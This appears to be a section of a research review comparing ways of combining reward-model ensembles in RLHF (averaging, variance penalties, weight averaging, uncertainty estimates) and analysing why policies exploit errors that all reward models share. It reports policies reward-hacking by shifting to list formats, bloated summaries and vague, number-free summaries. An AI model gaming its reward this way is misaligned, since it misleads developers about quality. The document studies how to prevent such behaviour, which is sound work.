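Few of these experiments show whether the penalty improves on averaging. Fu and Xue (2026) compare the two indirectly in *UMM-RM*. Using the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, they repeated much of Coste and colleagues' procedure, including 3,000 PPO steps and a KL coefficient of 0.01. They trained their reward models on AlpacaFarm's human preferences and used four in each ensemble.

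Their own method, UMM-RM, is meant to give a single reward model the benefits of an ensemble. It makes eight copies, called experts, of some of the network's layers. One expert is always active, and a router chooses which of the other seven to use for each token. After training, the method merges all eight into one network by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Scoring a response then takes no longer than with an ordinary reward model, whereas the four-member ensemble took four times as long.

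A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged responses from a policy trained with UMM-RM against responses from policies trained with each kind of ensemble. The table gives the percentage of comparisons UMM-RM won and lost, for versions with four or six routed experts active per token. The remaining 60% to 74% were ties.

| Opponent | UMM-RM, four active | UMM-RM, six active |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11.8 to 17.1 | 22.0 to 17.6 |
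| Variance penalty | 16.5 to 9.6 | 23.9 to 13.7 |
| Worst-case rule | 27.0 to 9.6 | 28.3 to 11.5 |

Plain averaging was the hardest rule for both versions of UMM-RM to beat, and the worst-case rule was the easiest. This suggests that averaging was the best of the three and the variance penalty second, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found in PPO. The comparison is indirect, with many ties, and the gap between averaging and the penalty is modest for the version with six active experts. But it does not support the idea that subtracting the variance improves on the mean.

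Fu and Xue also tested how well the reward models predicted people's choices between responses in a dataset about helpfulness. Averaging was right 55.0% of the time, the worst-case rule 54.8% and the variance penalty 54.6%. A single reward model was right only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Combining models raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, whichever rule was used. Reward models this weak may disagree for reasons that have little to do with whether a response is exploiting them.

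An experiment outside language modelling suggests the opposite. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained agents to cross a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid also contained traps that gave a visible reward of 4 points but lowered the true reward. Each agent had an ensemble of five estimates of how much reward an action would eventually bring, and three simulated annotators supplied further ratings.

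Singha starts from the mean-variance formula, with a reference to Markowitz, but replaces subtraction with division, partly because subtraction can make a positive score negative. The score of an action is

μ / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h)),

where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. Here α and β are weights for the two kinds of disagreement, and this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. On the smallest grid, an agent with a single estimate visited traps 16.2 times per episode late in training. Using an ensemble without the discount reduced this only to 14.8. Discounting by the ensemble's disagreement reduced it to 4, and adding the annotators' disagreement reduced it to about zero.

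In this setting, nearly all the benefit came from acting on the disagreement. But Singha programmed one annotator to rate the traps as moderately attractive and another to rate them erratically, so the annotators' disagreement marked the traps by design. Some figures are also inconsistent. Singha reports that the gap between the agent's visible and true returns fell to 3.2, but the returns in the same table are 9.1 and −4.0, a gap of 13.1.

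The division rule would not carry over easily to reward models, whose scores can be negative. Dividing a mean score of −2 by a denominator of 2 gives −1, so uncertainty improves the score. Singha's proof that the rule behaves well requires positive scores. The zero of a reward model's scale is also arbitrary, yet adding a constant to every score could change which response the rule selects.

### What a gold model leaves out

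A gold model costs less than human judges and lets experimenters change one condition at a time, such as the proportion of wrong labels. Failure in a simulation is good evidence against a method, because simulations omit several difficulties that developers face with human judges.

The most important omission for ensembles is systematic human error. Coste and colleagues added wrong labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, but these labels did not consistently favour one kind of response, whereas human errors often do. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices will score the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. Every member of the ensemble will learn the same bonus, so the bonus will not add to the variance that the rule penalises. In a simulation, any preference for length in the gold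 model counts as part of the true reward, not as an error.

A gold model can also fail to penalise errors that a person would notice, so a better gold score does not guarantee that the facts are right. In one example, Coste and colleagues asked their trained policies for the closest airport to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub, a typical symptom of over-optimisation. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a shorter and more varied answer, but it placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

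Gold models are also less reliable on unfamiliar responses. Although the policy is not trained against the gold model, it may move towards text that was absent from the training data of both the gold model and the reward models. If they all overrate that text, the gold score will stay high and the experiment will underestimate over-optimisation. This is more likely when the models share training data. In Fu and Xue's experiment, the 13-billion-parameter gold model was trained on the same human preferences as the small reward models.

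Dai and colleagues also note that models judge more consistently than people do. For a more realistic test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and asked GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies. The policy trained with ordinary PPO did slightly better than the initial model after 79 training steps but beat it in 47% of comparisons after 158, so the decline seen with gold models also appeared with GPT-4o as the judge. At 158 steps, the worst-case rule reached 52% and their own method 62%. They did not include the variance penalty in this test.

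## Does it work with human preference data, and is the variance term what helps?

Eisenstein and colleagues compared rules for combining reward models trained on human annotations. In most of their tests, plain averaging did about as well as, or slightly better than, averaging with a penalty for disagreement. Starting each reward model from its own pretraining run helped much more.

### The experiment

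The study, presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, covers three tasks. The policy summarises Reddit posts in the first and writes the next reply in a conversation with an assistant in the second. In both, the reward models learn from people's choices between outputs. In the third, the policy summarises news articles, and the reward models score only whether the summary is factually consistent with the article.

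Each ensemble combines five of the 25 reward models trained for each task and size. A pretraining ensemble has one member from each of the five T5 pretraining runs, which differed in starting weights and in the text sampled. A fine-tuning ensemble has five members from the same pretraining run.

For best-of-n sampling, Eisenstein and colleagues used up to 64 candidates for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue. For PPO, they trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each of several KL coefficients. Coste and colleagues had instead tracked the gold score during a single run, but a policy in mid-training may score lower than one at the same KL distance that has trained for longer.

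People supplied the training labels, but language models judged the finished policies. One was T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, fine-tuned as a reward model on the same preference data as the ensembles. It correctly predicted 79.5% of held-out choices between Reddit summaries, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model not trained on the preference data. It compared each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the majority vote decided the winner. This took so much computation that Eisenstein and colleagues used this judge only for policies trained with the largest reward models.

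The penalised rule subtracts one standard deviation from the mean. The experiment therefore tests penalising disagreement in general, but not the variance formula, which penalises small disagreements less than the standard deviation does.

### Reward models that agree on test data but not on the winner

The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet they often chose different responses. The table shows how often two 3-billion-parameter models picked the same winner from the same set of candidates:

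| Task | Candidates | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 50% |
| Reddit summaries | 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |
| Dialogue | 2 | 86.0% | 81.2% | 50% |
| Dialogue | 16 | 54.7% | 43.6% | 6.3% |
| Dialogue | 32 | 46.6% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the best few of 64 candidates may be almost equally good. The scores that other reward models give the winner are more informative. On Reddit summaries, an average response scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the 3-billion-parameter model that selected it, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to models from other runs. The improvement over an average response is therefore 24% smaller when measured by models from other runs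 than by the selecting model. Scoring with models from the same run reveals less than half of this overestimate, because they share some of the selecting model's errors.

The proportion is also 24% with only two candidates. We would expect a constant proportion if the two models' scores were normally distributed with a correlation of about 0.76. In this range, then, best-of-n sampling seems to produce an ordinary selection effect, in which a fixed share of the winner's lead comes from the quirks of the model used to select it.

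During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, particularly with a weak KL penalty, and was lower when the two models came from different pretraining runs.

They attribute this to underspecification, which means that many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Suppose annotators prefer summaries that are both short and clear. One reward model may learn to reward shortness and another clarity, and both will predict the annotators' choices well. The two models disagree once the policy starts writing summaries that are short and unclear. Pretraining affects which of these features a model learns, so models from separate pretraining runs are more likely to differ.

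### Averaging and penalising in best-of-n sampling

The T5-XXL judge compared the winner under each rule with an ordinary response from the reference policy. These are the win rates for pretraining ensembles, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue:

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
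| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The penalty beat the mean only for the smallest reward models on summaries, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest high variance may be a bigger problem. With the largest models, the penalty scored half a point lower than the mean on summaries and 1.9 points lower on dialogue, where it lost about half of what averaging had gained. The median, which ignores extreme scores without penalising disagreement, also did slightly worse than the mean with the largest models, at 88.9% on summaries and 79.8% on dialogue.

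Results for fine-tuning ensembles are similar. Across twelve comparisons (two kinds of ensemble, two tasks and three model sizes), averaging raised the win rate over a single model by a mean of 2.9 percentage points, and subtracting the standard deviation then lowered it by a mean of 0.5. The penalty did better than averaging alone in three of the twelve, all on summaries and none with the largest models.

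Using separate pretraining runs made a bigger difference than the choice of rule. With the largest models on summaries, averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised the win rate from 85.3% to 87.3%, while averaging five from different runs raised it to 90.0%. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the ensemble from different runs also did better on summaries, and the difference was statistically significant. On dialogue, the two types of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both clearly beat a single model.

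### Averaging and penalising in reinforcement learning

In PPO, the result depends on the KL coefficient as well as the rule, so the next table gives each rule's highest reward from the T5-XXL judge across the coefficients tested. "Penalised" again means the mean minus one standard deviation.

| Task | Size | Single model | Mean, different pretraining | Penalised, different pretraining | Mean, same pretraining | Penalised, same pretraining |
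|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | −0.40 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.36 |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 1.51 | 2.04 | 2.02 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 1.43 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 1.83 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.48 |

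With pretraining ensembles, averaging raises the reward by a mean of 0.39 points over the single model, and the penalty adds another 0.02. With fine-tuning ensembles, averaging raises it by 0.24, and the penalty then lowers it by 0.04. The published rewards have no margins of error, and effects as small as the penalty's could easily be noise.

A well-chosen KL coefficient may hide the benefit of the penalty, whose purpose is to protect a policy that optimises too hard. The dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models did optimise too hard. When the KL coefficient fell from 0.05 to 0.025, the reward fell under every rule:

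| Rule | Coefficient 0.05 | Coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.028 | −0.349 |
| Mean, different pretraining | 1.750 | 1.220 |
| Penalised, different pretraining | 1.696 | 0.636 |
| Mean, same pretraining | 1.503 | 0.041 |
| Penalised, same pretraining | 1.585 | 0.240 |

For the pretraining ensemble, the penalty made the decline worse. The median scored 1.166 at the lower coefficient, close to the mean, which suggests that 0.636 is not just due to large random variation between runs. For the fine-tuning ensemble, the penalty helped by 0.2 points. The smallest reward models show the same pattern on summaries at the lowest coefficient, 0.01, where the penalty lowered the reward from −0.82 to −0.96 for the pretraining ensemble and raised it from −1.31 to −1.19 for the fine-tuning ensemble.

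One possible explanation is that models from different pretraining runs disagree more about every response, including good ones, so subtracting a full standard deviation discards more useful information. A smaller multiple might have worked better, but Eisenstein and colleagues tested only one.

The results for the largest reward models leave the question open. As judged by T5-XXL, every ensemble of this size did best at the lowest KL coefficient tested, so none had reached the point where further optimisation does harm. But win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy, and Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate performance.

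### Exploits that survived averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policies' writing that had no basis in the annotators' choices. They trained one policy on the mean of a pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter models and compared it with policies trained on each member alone.

In dialogue, the policy learned to answer with lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data were lists, so the annotators had shown no preference for them. After training, roughly 50% of the policy's replies were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

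Reddit summaries became twice as long. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the policy's summaries were far longer than those in the data. The longest passage copied from the original post also doubled in length, although annotators had only slightly favoured copying.

Training for factual consistency instead quickly made the news summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong, and all five reward models gave it higher rewards. The ensemble helped only slightly on this task, and it hardly mattered whether its members came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues think the reward is so specific that every model leads the policy to the same simple strategy.

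These results are for the mean, so they do not directly show what a variance penalty would have done. A penalty probably would not have prevented the longer Reddit summaries or the missing numbers, because the policies trained on the individual models all changed in the same way. Its effect on lists is less certain, because two of the five single-model policies used them less. Their reward models might have scored lists lower, in which case the ensemble disagreed, or those policies might never have found a format that their reward models would have scored highly.

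Choosing models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a policy on language models' assessments of its solutions. The reward was the average log-probability of the answer "Yes" across four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, but the policy still found strategies that exploited all four. One of the four was the policy itself, so they were not fully independent.

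### Other ways to combine reward models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who designed the adapter ensembles, also directly compared the mean with a penalised mean. They trained ensembles of three 7-billion-parameter reward models on data that included human preferences, and used them to choose the best of 50, 100 or 200 responses. GPT-4 then compared the chosen responses with those from an older model. Subtracting 0.1 or 0.5 standard deviations made no significant difference, whether the ensemble members had their own adapters or only their own final layers. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger penalty than these, but subtracting too much is probably not the only reason their penalty didn't help.

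Ahmed and colleagues argue for the lowest score instead. They note that it needs no coefficient, and they cite Coste and colleagues' finding that an uncertainty penalty was no better at preventing over-optimisation. They also found that the lowest score is miscalibrated in a cautious direction, since its high-confidence predictions are right more often than their probabilities imply. However, their main PPO experiment compares ensembles that use the lowest score with a single reward model, not with the ensemble mean. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the lowest score with the mean in best-of-n sampling and found it worse in every case except the smallest models on summaries.

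Hahami and colleagues use an adversarial framework in which a weaker adversary brings the score closer to the mean. Their results on human preference data favour a weak adversary, at least when the reward models are reasonably accurate.

#### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained network, using different data orders and settings, then average the models' parameters instead of their scores. This produces a single reward model, so scoring a response takes no more computation than usual. The models must share a pretraining run because networks trained from separate starting points arrange what they have learned differently, and averaging their parameters usually produces a useless network.

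When the copies differ only slightly, averaging their parameters gives almost the same scores as averaging their predictions. The two methods give different results when the labels are noisy. After reversing 25% of the training labels, Ramé and colleagues found that the parameter-averaged network memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the averaged predictions did, and predicted preferences better on unfamiliar summaries.

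They explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction p of the fine-tuning runs learns a feature, averaging predictions gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because the feature must survive in both layers. Suppose 90% of runs learn that good summaries mention the main event, while 20% learn a coincidence that fits some wrong labels. Averaging predictions gives the useful feature 4.5 times the weight of the coincidence, and averaging parameters gives it about 20 times. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods, so Ramé and colleagues warn that if all the reward models rely on length, the averaged network will too.

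The tests used Reddit summaries, with a large language model supplying the preference labels in place of people. A policy trained with a reward model made by averaging the parameters of six reward models beat one trained with the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. It also did better than a policy trained on the average predictions of two models. That ensemble was limited to two to save computation, but averaging the parameters of only two models also gave better results than averaging their predictions. With enough training, the reward from a larger control model still fell, though later than with a single reward model.

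This improvement cannot come from a variance term, because a single averaged network has no disagreement to penalise. Ramé and colleagues list this lack of disagreement as a limitation, but add that Eisenstein and colleagues often found plain averaging comparable to rules that take uncertainty into account. A developer has to choose between weight averaging and separate pretraining runs, because weight averaging requires models that share a pretraining run.

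#### Work from 2026

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses plain averaging, with no variance term. It proves that if a policy exactly maximises the average score of n reward models minus a KL penalty, then as n grows, its true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward itself. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so going from one model to five cuts the upper bound on the gap by 55%, and halving the bound again takes twenty models.

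The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a training process whose errors average to zero for every response. This assumption fails for the list-formatted answers, for example, where most of the models seem to have erred in the same direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors for future work.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the variance penalty as a baseline for a method that needs only one reward model. The paper's reinforcement learning algorithm, a relative of PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that changes the sign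 pushes the policy the wrong way.

Ono and colleagues calculate how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign. For a response with advantage A, the answer is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the score, and h̄ is its average over the group. They then multiply A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose one response has an advantage of 1 and another −1, both with ‖h − h̄‖ = 2, and ε is 0.2. Then Δ is 0.5 for both, and their advantages shrink to 0.6 and −0.6. The method therefore makes an uncertain bad response look less bad, as statistical shrinkage does, whereas a variance penalty would make it look worse. Because it works with differences between responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary zero of the reward scale has no effect.

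This method had the highest win rate in most settings in simulations with gold reward models, which covered Reddit summaries and general instructions. The baselines included an ensemble with the variance penalty, Dai and colleagues' method, and AdvPO. The result shows that a developer can do without an ensemble, but it does not separate the effect of the variance penalty from the effect of averaging.

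### When the penalty earns its place

Coste and colleagues found that the penalty added 7 to 8 percentage points to the win rate in PPO, but Eisenstein and colleagues found almost no benefit. Several differences between their experiments could explain this. Coste and colleagues used reward models from a single pretraining run, reversed a quarter of the labels and trained with a very weak KL penalty or none. The closest match in Eisenstein and colleagues' study is the fine-tuning ensemble of the smallest models at the lowest KL coefficient, where the penalty did help on both tasks.

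Even in that case, other changes helped more. On dialogue, the penalty raised the reward from 0.04 to 0.24. Using models from different pretraining runs, with the plain mean, raised it to 1.22, and doubling the KL coefficient with the same ensemble raised it to 1.50. The penalty is therefore most useful to a developer who has only weak, similar reward models and cannot tell which KL coefficient is safe. In best-of-n sampling with larger models, the evidence gives no reason to add it.

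A calculation based on Afrin and Shihab suggests why the penalty can add so little to averaging. If each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part, each with a variance of 1, a single model's error has a variance of 2. Averaging five models leaves the shared part unchanged and cuts the variance of the individual part to 0.2, for a total of 1.2. Disagreement measures only the individual errors, which account for a sixth of the remaining variance. Removing them completely would reduce the variance by another 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 already removed by averaging. The penalty could do better only if disagreement were high on the same responses where the shared error is large.

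## Why does the policy find errors on which the models agree?

A penalty on disagreement can lower a response's score only where the reward models disagree. If all the models make the same error, it stays in every score. Once the penalty keeps other errors from raising the policy's reward, exploiting shared errors is the policy's best remaining way to gain reward without improving its responses.

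### What disagreement leaves out

Let reward model i give response y to prompt x the score

rᵢ(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(x, y) + eᵢ(x, y),

where r* is the true reward, b is the shared error and eᵢ is the individual error of model i. The average of K scores is m = r* + b + ē, where ē is the average individual error. Subtracting it from one model's score gives

rᵢ − m = eᵢ − ē.

The true reward and the shared error both cancel when the models' scores are compared, so disagreement depends only on the individual errors. It is the same whether the shared error is zero or five points.

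Suppose each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The shared error then has variance ρσ², and each individual error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Disagreement averages (1 − ρ)σ² if we divide the sum of squares by K − 1 (dividing by K makes it a fifth smaller for five models). The error of the mean score has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K.

For five models, in units of σ², this gives:

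| Correlation between errors | Average disagreement | Error variance of the mean | Error variance with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

As the models' errors become more correlated, their mean becomes less accurate and the models disagree less. When the errors are independent, disagreement overstates the error variance of the mean fivefold. At a correlation of 0.8, disagreement understates that variance more than fourfold, and adding a thousand models would hardly help.

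The scores alone do not determine ρ, because the true reward and the shared error enter every score in the same way. If five models' scores rise and fall together, the models may all be right or all be making the same mistake. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate measurement of the true reward, such as new human judgements of the same responses.

Suppose five reward models score a sound answer, worth 4, at 4.2, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0. They score a second answer, which is worth nothing because it rests on a study that does not exist, at 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.0. The mean, the median, the lowest score, the mean minus half the variance and the mean minus one standard deviation all rank the worthless answer higher, by 1.0 to 1.1 points. Raising λ widens its lead because its scores vary less. Scoring both answers relative to a reference response does not help either, because that removes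 only errors common to all responses to the prompt.

### Why optimisation favours shared errors

Choosing the best of a fixed set of candidates already shifts the balance. Suppose true rewards and errors both have a variance of 1 across the candidates, the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.8, and everything is normally distributed, with errors independent of true rewards. The winner's lead over an average candidate then divides in proportion to the variances:

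| Scores used to choose | True reward | Shared error | Individual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Mean of five models | 54% | 43% | 2% |
| Mean with all individual errors removed | 56% | 44% | 0% |

Averaging five models raises the winner's advantage in true reward by about 4%. A penalty that removed all error specific to individual models would add only another 1%, and would slightly raise the share of the lead that comes from shared error.

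Reinforcement learning has a stronger effect because it changes what the policy writes. Suppose five models agree about a response, and the policy finds a change that makes one of them overrate it by δ points. The mean rises by 0.2δ and the variance by 0.16δ², so at λ = 0.5 the penalised score rises by 0.2δ − 0.08δ². This gain peaks at 0.125 points, when δ is 1.25. If the change instead makes all five models overrate the response by δ, the variance stays the same and the penalised score rises by the full δ, however large.

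Over thousands of PPO steps, traits that raise the score become more common in the policy's outputs. Under the penalty, these are real improvements and traits that the reward models all overrate. The penalty does not create these shared errors, and a policy trained on the mean alone would exploit them too.

Training also leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues use this to explain why exploits such as list-formatted answers persisted in their ensembles. According to earlier work they cite, ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the models are close to undecided, but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

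Suppose, for example, that longer answers were better in the training comparisons, and five reward models learned to add 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05 points for every extra 100 words. Suppose too that extra words are worth nothing beyond the lengths in the data. An answer with 1,000 unnecessary words then gets an undeserved bonus of 10 points on average. The variance of the five bonuses is 0.125, so the penalty at λ = 0.5 is only 0.06 points. The disagreement grows with distance from the data, but far too slowly to offset the bonus, and the penalised score would keep rising until the answer was 80,000 words too long. Even if the models added between 0.5 and 1.5 points per 100 words, in equal steps, the penalised score would not peak until 800 unnecessary words.

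A small investor's errors do not grow in this way. Someone who overestimates a share's return by two percentage points is wrong by two points whether they buy $100 or $10,000 of it, because purchases of this size do not change the return. The investor also chooses from a fixed list of securities, while the policy can write responses that nobody has scored. A large fund may push prices up as it buys, but that cost appears in its accounts. When a policy exploits a shared error, the measured reward rises and the loss of quality appears only in a separate evaluation.

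### Does disagreement predict error?

Shared error would be less of a problem if the models tended to disagree most on the responses where it was largest. Disagreement would then be a useful warning, even though it does not measure shared error directly.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and compared each ensemble's predictions with the known probabilities. The members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model but had different final layers and were trained on different random samples of the data. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted preferences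 between two summaries, so the arbitrary zero point of each member's reward scale could not distort it.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to 13% of the variance. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate gives only the typical size of an error, and a prediction with a large typical error can still be right by luck. A variance computed from three models is also noisy, which may be why larger ensembles did better. Gleave and Irving mainly suspect the pretrained model that the members share. They say that fine-tuning works with little data because each reward model stays close to the pretrained one, but that this also keeps the members close to each other.

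They also tried using disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label for the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

The correlation between disagreement and quality can be much stronger on unusual responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in random seed, and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. They then trained a second policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and the other poorly, and on these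 responses the correlation was −0.70.

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, because disagreement is informative only when it is high. This fits the finding that the penalty helped more in PPO than in best-of-n sampling, where all the candidates come from the reference policy. However, the −0.70 looks better than it is, for two reasons. Their measure of disagreement is one model's score minus a multiple of the other's, so it rises when the other model gives a low score, which is itself a sign of poor quality. The sample also comes from a policy that searched for disagreement, so it contains few errors that both models share.

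*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents more positive results. Its reward models predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and an ensemble of them also measures disagreement. The paper reports that predictions with low uncertainty are far more reliable and lead to better-aligned policies. This is compatible with the weak correlations above, since discarding the most uncertain predictions can raise average accuracy even if many errors remain among the confident ones.

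#### Calibration on ordinary responses

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: ensembles of final layers, ensembles of low-rank adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian final layer. Each method gives every response a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses being compared do not overlap. The study ranks the methods by a metric that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

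The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of final layers did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that freeze the main network, because they depend entirely on its features. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

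All four methods were reasonably well calibrated in the cases the study examined in detail, which used generic starting models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. But calibration does not rule out shared errors. If five models all predict the same answer with 73% confidence and are right 73% of the time, they are perfectly calibrated but make all their mistakes together. The calibration measure for the intervals is also lenient, because it penalises intervals that are too narrow but not those that are too wide.

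The study leaves out policy training so that the uncertainty estimates can be judged separately. Its results therefore describe responses in a fixed benchmark, but a policy optimising against the scores will soon write other kinds of responses.

#### Disagreement during training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measured disagreement while a policy trained. They first trained three 14-billion-parameter policies with direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each policy had a different setting of the coefficient that keeps it close to its reference. They then trained each policy further against the mean score of three small reward models. The true reward was the proportion of school mathematics problems answered correctly.

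One might expect the most conservative policy to suffer least from over-optimisation. Sahoo and colleagues report the opposite:

| Coefficient in the first stage | Distance from the reward models' training data | Average disagreement | Over-optimisation damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | between the two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Damage here is the total amount by which the learned reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded the true reward. Disagreement rose with damage, even though the responses were slightly closer to the training data. If this result holds, disagreement reflects more than distance from the data.

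The evidence is weak, though. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation that Sahoo and colleagues report means little. The second stage penalised the more conservative policies more heavily for changing, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. By their measure, the learned reward lagged behind the true one for most of the training, and in one run the difference reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting reward that can be close to zero. They explain the result by saying that conservative training makes the policy's responses less varied, but the measured variety was nearly identical in all three cases. They trained on the mean with no variance penalty, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty would have prevented the damage.

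### Making the errors less alike

More diverse reward models improve all three results in the first table above. With five models, lowering the correlation between errors from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the error variance of the mean from 0.84σ² to 0.60σ² and raises the average disagreement from 0.2σ² to 0.5σ². More of the error then appears as disagreement, which the penalty can act on, although plain averaging also improves.

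Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one. By the formula, if the smaller models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their variance could be up to 40% higher than the larger models' before their mean became less accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs help, and published their 15 pretrained networks so that others can build such ensembles without repeating the pretraining.

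Diversity has a limit, because all the models learn from the same human choices, including any systematic mistakes in them.

### Measuring distance from the data

Another approach is to distrust responses that are unlike the training data, whether or not the models agree about them. Eisenstein and colleagues call for methods of this kind, but warn that Monte Carlo dropout is not one of them and may fail in the same way as an ensemble.

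The margin that Zhang and colleagues use in AdvPO grows as a response's features move away from those in the data. But it assumes that the score is a linear function of the features, and the estimated uncertainty about that function can be very small. Suppose one feature is length in hundreds of words, and a Bayesian final layer is trained on 10,000 pairs of answers whose lengths differ by 100 words. The estimated bonus per hundred words then has a variance of about 1/10,000. For an answer with 1,000 extra words, this adds 10²/10,000, or 0.01, to the variance of the score. The margin would therefore be small even though the answer does not deserve the bonus. It would reveal the error only if the network has other features that change when answers become too long.

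Dai and colleagues avoid this assumption by checking how likely each token was in the preference data. Tokens that were likely enough count as supported and keep their ordinary estimated value, so the method does not distort comparisons between familiar responses, whereas a variance penalty can. When policies trained with other methods began to over-optimise, the number of unsupported tokens in their responses rose sharply. Under Dai and colleagues' method the number stayed low, and the gold score kept rising at KL distances where that of a policy with an ordinary KL penalty had already declined.

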